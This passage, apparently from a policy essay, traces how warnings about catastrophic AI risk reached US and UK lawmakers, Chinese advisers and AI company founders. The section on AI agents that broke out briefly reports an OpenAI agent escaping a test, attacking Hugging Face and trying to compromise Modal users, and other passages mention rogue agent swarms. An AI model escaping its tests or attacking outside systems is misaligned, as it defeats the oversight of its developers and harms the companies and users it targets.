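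On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the bill. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December.

In the later stages of this story, Sanders plainly passed on what others told him, but it is much less clear that the ideas came through intermediaries at the beginning. He also drew on more than a few trusted researchers, taking material from company heads, a former employee and a hacking incident. He relied on a small group mostly when choosing speakers, and Hinton and Tegmark each appeared twice. Some speakers had also helped make the case for AI risk themselves. Tegmark's institute organised the pause letter, and Ajeya Cotra, the third speaker on the programme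 for 16 September, had argued in 2022 that unchecked development would probably end in an AI takeover. Cotra had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and could offer senators first-hand evidence as well as an argument.

Sanders may struggle to persuade Republican colleagues, because members follow colleagues who want much the same things, and few Republicans think he does. According to Pekingnology, Fox News attacked the April panel for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and the *Washington Post* published a hostile editorial. In the week of the briefing, a Republican senator tried to hurry through a bill requiring a kill switch, and another Republican stopped it with a single objection, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Hinton had told CNN that a kill switch would not work for long.

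The bill that seemed to have better prospects that month reached senators by a different route. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had wanted to limit regulation, said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving comments on the draft directly to Senate staff.

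### Members who could judge for themselves

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, has a doctorate in physics and used to design computer chips. He first programmed neural networks in the 1990s at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. He has said that he became much more worried about AI over about five years because AI algorithms develop in a way that resembles evolution, and many living things have evolved to deceive. Others have made similar arguments, and Foster may have read them. But he could check the comparison against what he already knew, so the first condition, mediation, probably doesn't hold in his case.

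Lieu is a less clear case. He can follow the technical argument, but he also signed the 2023 statement alongside the people who made that argument. His bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require an AI kill switch came in July 2026 in response to an admission by OpenAI, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill looks more like a reaction to an event than to a person.

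Don Beyer, the other member who often comes up as an example, went back to university because he was already interested in AI. In his case the concern may have led to the training, so his example doesn't show that understanding the technology makes people fear it.

### Counting members of Congress

Two counts give some idea of how far these arguments have spread. The first comes from a survey featured in January 2026 on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of posts from an online forum. The survey used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. It used another, GPT-4o, to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction and how far they focused on competition with China. GPT-4o rated about 20 members as taking AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement from 151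 members.

The author checked many of the quotations and a sample of the scores, and warned that the scores were noisy. The headline figure also needs careful reading, because members can take AGI seriously without fearing it. Seven of the 21 members listed were worried mainly about losing a race to China. The members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats, but belief in AGI showed no obvious party split.

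The second count is a running tally by the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies Congress on advanced AI. By mid-2026, the group had found 40 current members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023 but still only about 7% of Congress. The tally includes members regardless of their views on the subject. The January survey used a stricter standard, so the two figures do not show that the number doubled in six months.

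Neither count records where the members got the idea, but what they said sometimes suggests a source. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, said that experts who helped to create the technology call it an existential threat, and that "we might want to listen". Beyer had reasoned the same way about Hinton. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared people facing superintelligence to Neanderthals meeting modern humans, but didn't cite anyone. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have overrun the human race, and told Congress to treat it as a wake-up call.

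The same hearing contains one of the few exchanges on record in which a lawmaker took up a witness's idea. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, had testified that superintelligence was an existential threat. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, said his testimony "makes clear" that it was one of the largest existential threats, then asked what would happen if a country lost control of its own systems. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quoted her question, including the reference to Beall. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, told Beall that the session had probably "scared the hell out of" many members.

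If Anyone Builds It, the campaign site for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, now lists Tokuda's statement among the views of elected officials. Its page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* omits the statement's opening reference to Beall, so a visitor would take the view to be Tokuda's alone. This also affects the counts, because Beall's group both lobbies members and tallies those who speak. If a member repeats what a lobbyist has just told her, the tally goes up by one, even though nobody outside the original circle has examined the argument.

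Members do hear other views. At the private roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the guests whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Beall, who attended, talked about national security. Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar works, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", according to Rep. Min's office. Crane therefore heard no expert consensus, which under Haas's theory left him free to pick whichever answer suited him.

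### Staff paid from outside

So far, the people passing on these arguments have mostly been ones lawmakers could see and name. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a less visible route. American law allows nonprofit organisations to pay the salaries of fellows who work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was funding more than a dozen people to work on AI and related subjects in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

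Horizon fellows were working in influential offices. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, had three main allies on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biological threats. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

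Critics made two charges. The first was that a focus on speculative dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made this argument. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, added that Congress might act on AI only once, and so needed to pick the right problem.

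The other criticism concerned the funders' ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board. Raji thought licensing would protect such companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects where their funders wanted particular policies.

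The funders and their partners disputed nearly all of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had no active role in selecting or placing the fellows, that it also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that talk of financial motives was "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Both pointed out that other groups also pay for fellows. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also said ideological diversity was valued.

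Staff like these are a separate route from outside experts, and the four conditions apply to them differently. Hinton gets an hour with senators, who know who he is and what he thinks. A fellow may spend a year in the office, help to draft the bill and decide which experts the senator meets. The senator trusts the fellow as a member of staff, but may know little about who pays the salary. That was the main complaint of David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, and he called for full disclosure. Funding is also a new form of concentration here. There were many fellows, and they may have disagreed with each other, but a single foundation paid for most of them and for much of the work of the think tanks they might consult. The foundation had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about $97 million, and RAND, a much older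 research institution, more than $15 million that year.

Politico's evidence shows where the fellows worked much more clearly than what they changed. Blumenthal's plan for licences fits the charge, but Altman had publicly asked Congress for licences in May 2023, at a hearing Blumenthal chaired. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably interested in AI already, so fellows would likely end up in offices working on AI bills even if they had no influence.

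The investigation's clearest example of persuasion involves an outside witness, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. He shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and later testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which implies that he was already frightened before he heard it.

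Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Congress employs so few people who understand technology. Schumer's forums that autumn did little to bring in people from outside the network. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, complained beforehand that the forums limited who was in the conversation. Photographs from the first closed session show two Horizon fellows attending.

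### Scientists in China

In China, too, a few senior scientists have told their government that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has spoken of "existential risks". In 2023, Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed the extinction statement and briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. Yao and other Chinese scientists have also met Hinton, Bengio and Russell at a series of private dialogues, similar to the conferences where American and Soviet physicists discussed missiles.

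The Chinese scientists hold official advisory posts, an advantage few of their Western counterparts share. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng has served on it. At Sanders's panel, Xue explained that the committee first drew up general principles, then the government passed laws on data and personal information, and later it issued rules for products such as chatbots.

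Access of this kind should make a two-step flow easier, and the Communist Party's leaders called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety. But most of the rules that Xue described deal with data, false information and the protection of children, which the government had its own reasons to regulate, so they are weak evidence that the scientists' fears of losing control of AI have shaped policy. An outsider also cannot easily tell whether an adviser persuaded the leadership or was picked because he already agreed with it.

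Zeng's view also differed in part from the Western argument. He told Sanders that AI is "a mirror" and that his institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat, each with a counterpart in human behaviour. He thinks people could one day live alongside a superintelligence that cares about them, and said so when Krueger was more pessimistic. He also said that a perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible.

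### The fight over state laws

The biggest legislative victory for AI safety advocates in 2025 owed rather little to any of these scientists. In May, the House passed a large budget bill by a single vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Most American rules on AI are state laws, so the moratorium would have removed nearly all of them, and Congress offered nothing to replace them.

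Technology companies lobbied hard for the clause in the Senate. Transformer reported that a group funded by Meta was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements. People with little else in common opposed the clause. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote against it in the *Washington Post*, and the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul asked their leader to remove it.

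Both sides needed Senator Blackburn of Tennessee. She had spent years on laws to protect children online and feared that the moratorium would block them. Cruz, who was leading the effort to pass it, offered her a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws, and she accepted. Within about a day, child safety groups had gathered more than a hundred signatures urging her to change her mind. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that studies how law should deal with advanced AI, reviewed the new text and concluded that the exemption would not protect the laws she cared about. Blackburn dropped the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

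This case illustrates influence through trusted people at least as well as any involving Hinton. Blackburn could not easily have worked out for herself how courts would read the exception. Specialists in AI law did that, and groups she had worked with for years gave her a reason to care about the answer. Neither the specialists nor the groups had to be famous. But governors and the other Republican senators were also pressing her, and no one can say which of all these people she would have ignored.

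She was persuaded by an argument about children and the wording of an exemption. She did not need to believe that AI might escape human control, and most of the 99 senators who voted with her had never said they believed this.

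## Can these arguments reach lawmakers without trusted researchers?

The fight over state laws moved nearly the whole Senate, but nobody involved had to believe that people could lose control of AI. Since late 2024, staff at ControlAI, a British campaign group, have tried something harder by asking members of the UK's legislatures to add their names to a warning about human extinction. They began with no contacts in Parliament, and no Nobel laureate came to the meetings. The campaign still made much more progress than we would expect if lawmakers needed to hear this case from a trusted scientist in person, although trusted people did matter at two points.

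### Writing to strangers

Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who led the briefings, is an economist and international affairs specialist by training, not an AI researcher. She first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to members regardless of their interests and kept writing to those who didn't answer. She counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these, and only their staff came to the other 14. About 42% of her sample were MPs, 35% sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

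She asked each of them to support a short statement saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

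García Martínez (2025) reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she had met by mid-May 2025 had signed the statement. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at about 48.5% in an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster.

She judged that 80 to 85% of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from asking ChatGPT to help with tasks such as writing a speech. One staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so a free 45-minute explanation was useful to them. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

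ControlAI therefore got meetings with parliamentarians without a trusted researcher. Its campaign fits two conditions of the two-step account very well. The parliamentarians heard the argument second-hand and mostly from one person, though they had no particular reason to trust her.

### Borrowed authority

García Martínez wrote that, as an adviser at a campaign group, she lacked "the authority or perceived credibility" to make the case convincingly on her own. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to defend an outlandish claim as a stranger.

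So she opened with the scientists' 2023 extinction statement and handed over the list of signatories. She explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were and pointed out the heads of the AI companies, and sometimes a parliamentarian noticed Bill Gates. She then explained why these people were worried, starting with the fact that developers train AI systems on data rather than writing them line by line, and do not really understand how the resulting systems work. If someone objected that the company heads were advertising their products, she replied that Hinton had left Google to speak out and that some employees had given up valuable shares to do the same.

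Trusted researchers first mattered here. They weren't present, but the briefing depended on their reputations. A scientist has limited time for politicians, whereas an adviser can use the same list of signatures in every meeting. But a parliamentarian cannot question a list, so anyone who wanted to know how an AI system might escape control, or how likely Hinton thought this was, had to rely on García Martínez.

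The wording of ControlAI's statement also makes signatures hard to interpret. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so it is true even if they are wrong. A cautious peer could sign the statement without believing that AI might cause extinction. The sentence about national and global security commits signatories to a view about superintelligence, but a much milder one. A signature is good evidence that a parliamentarian noticed the issue and thought it safe to support action publicly, but weaker evidence of what they believe about extinction.

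### Introductions from colleagues

According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because each had to take a position that no colleague had taken. The number then grew steadily as she gave more briefings. After it reached 40 or 50, she says, supporters began introducing her to other members, and MPs found it easier to join once they saw trusted colleagues involved.

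The published figures partly support this. By mid-May 2025, one-third of the 70 or so lawmakers briefed had become supporters, which is about 24, or roughly four a month since systematic briefing began. By December ControlAI had passed 100 supporters, gaining about 11 a month since May. García Martínez gave only about 70 more introductory briefings between May and the following February, fewer than the number of new supporters in that time, so some of them must have signed without one.

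The evaluation's figures also suggest that colleagues account for a good number of the supporters. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a new parliamentarian, a success rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, leaving nearly 50 of the 125 unexplained. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten supporters to emails from constituents. Some of the others may have signed after an email from ControlAI itself.

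This is the second place where trust mattered again, and it is closer to what Katz had in mind than anything Hinton has done. The members who vouched for the campaign were peers of the people they influenced and were not experts on AI. One of them, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, has become the campaign's public face. This also resembles Adam Zelizer's experiment, in which briefing a legislator's officemate seemed to add most when the legislator was also due to be briefed.

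The second phase may have been faster for reasons other than colleagues' influence. Constituents also sent more emails in the second half of 2025, García Martínez had been improving her explanation, and AI was in the news more. The acceleration didn't last, either. The campaign gained about 25 supporters between December and early May, or five a month, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July. García Martínez had written that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches and debates, but the list of signatories was growing more slowly. ControlAI may have reached most of the members who were easy to persuade, or it may have started asking existing supporters for more, since by then it wanted a ban on superintelligence.

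### How strong is the evidence?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The authors disclosed all this and invited criticism, but they also chose the comparison campaigns and concluded that ControlAI deserved more money.

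The ranking depends heavily on who counts as a lawmaker. ControlAI's 125 lawmakers include 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. Counting only MPs, using the evaluation's figures, gives a different result.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
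| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The claim that ControlAI recruited faster than established campaigns does not hold for MPs, but ControlAI still did well for a team with about three people working on Parliament. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people in the same role and about 200,000 members of the public writing to MPs, and it asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment. Voters and newspapers had argued about Europe for decades before the People's Pledge began, whereas hardly any politicians had taken a public position on extinction from AI when ControlAI started.

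None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without the briefings. ControlAI approached everyone, so there is no similar group of uncontacted parliamentarians to compare them with. Those who agreed to meet a stranger about superintelligence were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored the email, and the 48.5% applies only to those who came. García Martínez herself names two other causes of the growing interest, the spread of sexualised deepfake images and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI could have learned much more by choosing at random whom to contact first, then checking after a few months whether those members had said more about AI than the ones still waiting.

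The campaign has had some effect on parliamentary business. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened many lives, critical infrastructure or national security. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared, and no law has resulted from the campaign.

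British governments write most of the laws that Parliament passes, and ministers hear about AI mainly from the industry. lgonza and the co-author went through official records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department held 314 of the industry meetings, around five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all organisations from outside the industry had 28 between them.

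The comparison is not like-for-like, as the evaluation acknowledges, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers while companies concentrate on ministers, whose job includes meeting affected businesses. The records do not show what anyone said or whether it changed a decision. But they do suggest that emailing strangers works much better with backbenchers, who have time and few advisers, than with the people who decide government policy.

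### Aides in Washington

In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in around nine months, with the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff. In Britain, nine out of ten introductory briefings had been with parliamentarians. In Washington the listener is usually an aide, who then has to persuade a member, and the member's trust in the aide matters more than the aide's trust in the visitor.

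Other early meetings with congressional staff suggest that the conversation was often basic. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who found in December 2024 that staff in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's local office asked for help explaining what a data centre was. García Martínez had met similar surprise in London when she said that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being switched off.

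The Center for AI Policy, an American group that pressed for strong safety laws, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years before it ran out of money. By its own account, three offices accepted its changes to draft bills, though it could not say what difference its work had made overall. Such meetings can inform an aide, but whether they change a member's view of AI depends on conversations inside the office that the advocate doesn't hear.

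Direct outreach can lead lawmakers to hear from researchers, as happened in Canada. One ControlAI staff member without scientific standing met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months. ControlAI (2026) credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where the witnesses included Max Tegmark, David Krueger and Malo Bourgon. Two of the witnesses had also spoken at Bernie Sanders's panel in Washington.

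### A model that found flaws in software

Events can also get lawmakers' attention without anyone persuading them of a theory. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company held it back from general release. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time, so anyone with a similar model could have used them to break into computers.

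On 13 May Anthropic's representatives demonstrated the company's Mythos model to the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors, with no scientist or campaigner acting as an intermediary. Nickel and Miller (2026) reported in *House Homeland gets live demonstration of Anthropic’s Mythos model* that James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat on the committee, said the session "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats".

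The same day, 35 members of the House wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about Mythos. More than half were Republicans, while the members who worry publicly about extinction are mostly Democrats. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026), they asked for a plan to handle the flood of newly discovered flaws, a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access to models like Mythos, and a way to spot sudden jumps in what AI can do. They argued that agencies must be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". Members with very different forecasts could therefore sign the letter, which doesn't mention extinction.

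Mythos seems to have changed what these members believed about hacking. They treated its abilities as a fact that required a response, and extended the lesson to biological and nuclear research. The change was small for some signatories, such as Don Beyer, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, who had been worried about AI for years. Specialists also influenced what the members asked for. The footnotes cite two proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, by the researchers Miles Brundage and Sella Nevo. But for evidence of the danger, the members relied mainly on Anthropic's own reports.

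### A postponed executive order

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out any reading of it as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026).

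Mythos had made some action likely, but its form depended on people the president listened to. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credited three officials with reviving the order: chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had discussed Mythos with all three at the White House. This was a two-step flow, from a developer to senior officials to the president. Advocates' opponents have trusted advisers too, and the call from one of them, Sacks, worked against the order.

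California Insider reported that Sanders said Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat". If he had, the threat he acknowledged was to computer networks. In September Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He could accept that a model was dangerous enough for the government to test and still reject the argument about losing control of one.

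### AI agents that broke out

The incidents of summer 2026 were closer to what that argument describes. The agent that escaped an OpenAI test in July and attacked Hugging Face was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised, and by then someone had already reported the attack to the FBI. Reuters then revealed that the same agent had tried to compromise users of another company, Modal. Lawmakers could now point to a real case of the kind of escape researchers had been describing for years.

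Lawmakers did not all notice the attack at once. Luciana Berger told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find news of it. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill requiring a kill switch that month, but the larger reaction in Congress did not come until September. An event can have little effect on legislators who haven't heard of it, and newspapers still decide how prominently to report it.

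Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made the clearest statement that the incidents changed minds, writing to congressional leaders that attacks by swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about AI's ability to damage computer systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were asking for a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate advanced AI. Both had supported this kind of oversight before the attacks, so the doubts were presumably other people's. Hawley also planned to investigate OpenAI and sent Sam Altman, its chief executive, 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack.

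Even these senators concluded something fairly narrow, that AI agents can wreak havoc on computer networks. Campaigners supplied the further argument needed to conclude that an AI system could become impossible for anyone to stop. In September the coalition that ARI had joined told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts made it clear that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Someone who thinks the escape was a careless mistake by OpenAI could accept every fact in that letter and reject its conclusion. The events strengthened the evidence for the campaigners' explanation, but lawmakers still had to decide whose explanation to believe.

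### Developers' own warnings

Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Common Dreams, his colleague Samuel Marks said people who believed this kept working because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build powerful AI first.

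These warnings reached Congress directly and noticeably affected its agenda. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the safety bill that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating. Cruz's involvement is the most interesting because a year earlier he had led the effort to stop states from regulating AI. If an unknown researcher's post changed his mind, it is a very strong case of one-step influence.

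There are reasons to doubt it. The sources were anonymous, and crediting a dramatic resignation may have suited them. The hacking incidents had already made a bill more attractive, and OpenAI was emailing congressional offices that week, urging them to pass safety legislation. The proposals were also much milder than the warning. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A senator who believed AI might kill everyone by 2030 would probably want more than that. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that Cruz said there would be no committee action before the November elections.

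The post therefore changed what Congress was paying attention to, but there is much less evidence that it changed what members believed. The senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong still wanted to rely on colleagues for guidance about AI, and supported a new select committee on the subject. The member said it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI when a committee could "do that work for me".

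Politicians can also take a developer's warning in opposite ways. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought the case for action was simple because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Trump found this suspicious. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", then called the danger a hoax.

Companies also speak to politicians in private, usually about policy. In June Altman met the House speaker Mike Johnson, the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and Sanders, among others, as OpenAI released a plan for regulating advanced AI. Transformer reported that the plan would have the government test the most capable models but would give it no power to block them. OpenAI had a large financial stake in the matter, and an office that relied on it for both the warning and the remedy would have had no independent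 opinion on either.

### Books, films and paid creators

For about a decade, wealthy donors who worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions. More recently they have also tried to reach the public, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen established creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted then was about AI's effects on society. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger from superhuman AI, has 5.8 million YouTube views.

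ControlAI reached a much larger audience by paying creators than through its own channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. A video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on the science programme *SciShow* had 1.8 million. But a paid creator may not believe the message. Hank Green, who runs *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. His viewers may trust him to explain a subject fairly, but he was not vouching for the conclusion the way Hinton does.

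A large audience has not made extinction a leading public worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked it lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The finding is fairly credible because the foundation would probably have preferred a different answer. The videos may still have had an effect, since concern about extinction might have been even lower without them, but nobody has tested them with an experiment like the one on progressive creators in 2024.

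Only a little of this reaches lawmakers directly. Beyer recommends Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he was raising existential risk on the House task force before it came out. Sanders appeared in a viral video with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI systems evade control, but there Sanders was helping to make the media rather than learning from it. García Martínez found newspaper articles useful in her meetings, and parliamentarians often asked to keep them. She used the articles and opinion polls mainly to show that the public cared, and relied on other evidence to show that the danger was real.

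Media campaigns can also work through voters. ControlAI gives people a tool for writing to their representatives, and more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used it to send over 160,000 messages. In Britain, by the evaluation's estimate, more than 10,000 emails produced five to ten signatures, or about one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two people who attended. The emails may have done more than this suggests, since MPs who had heard from constituents would have been readier to accept a meeting. Their main effect was probably to make MPs aware that some voters cared about AI. Foster has said that AI is "consistently one of the top issues" when he talks to voters in Illinois, but if the Seismic Foundation is right, most of them are probably thinking about their jobs.

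## How did safety ideas reach AI developers?

People who feared advanced AI were present from the start at the companies that became Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas campaigners had to gain access to Parliament and Congress. Most of these people had become convinced of the danger before they founded or joined the companies, so ControlAI's method of briefing strangers has no real counterpart here.

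### Founders who were already worried

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Two years earlier he had ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction soon after AI reached human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In September 2026 he was still warning that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

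Legg had written about the danger himself and, as a founder of DeepMind, could act on it, so nobody had to relay the argument to the company. Outsiders helped mainly with money. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute helped to organise.

Sam Altman seems to have got much of the argument about AI risk from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit, that AI development almost certainly could not be stopped, and that it would be good for someone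 other than Google to build AI first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai", though Yudkowsky had not intended his warnings to have that effect.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was working at Google in 2016 when he, Paul Christiano and four others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned general worries about badly behaved AI into problems engineers could work on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the lack of easy answers made him wonder whether to work in the field. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI, and that a careful company could make other companies' models safer as well as its own. He founded Anthropic on this theory in 2021 with six former OpenAI colleagues.

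Founders have reasons to describe themselves as conscientious, and Amodei was looking back over ten years. But Legg's thesis, Altman's blog post and the 2016 paper were written when none of the three men had a powerful AI model to sell, so they are good evidence that the worry came early. They are much weaker evidence of what the companies did about it, since a founder can believe that AI threatens humanity and conclude that he should therefore build it himself.

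### Hiring people who agreed

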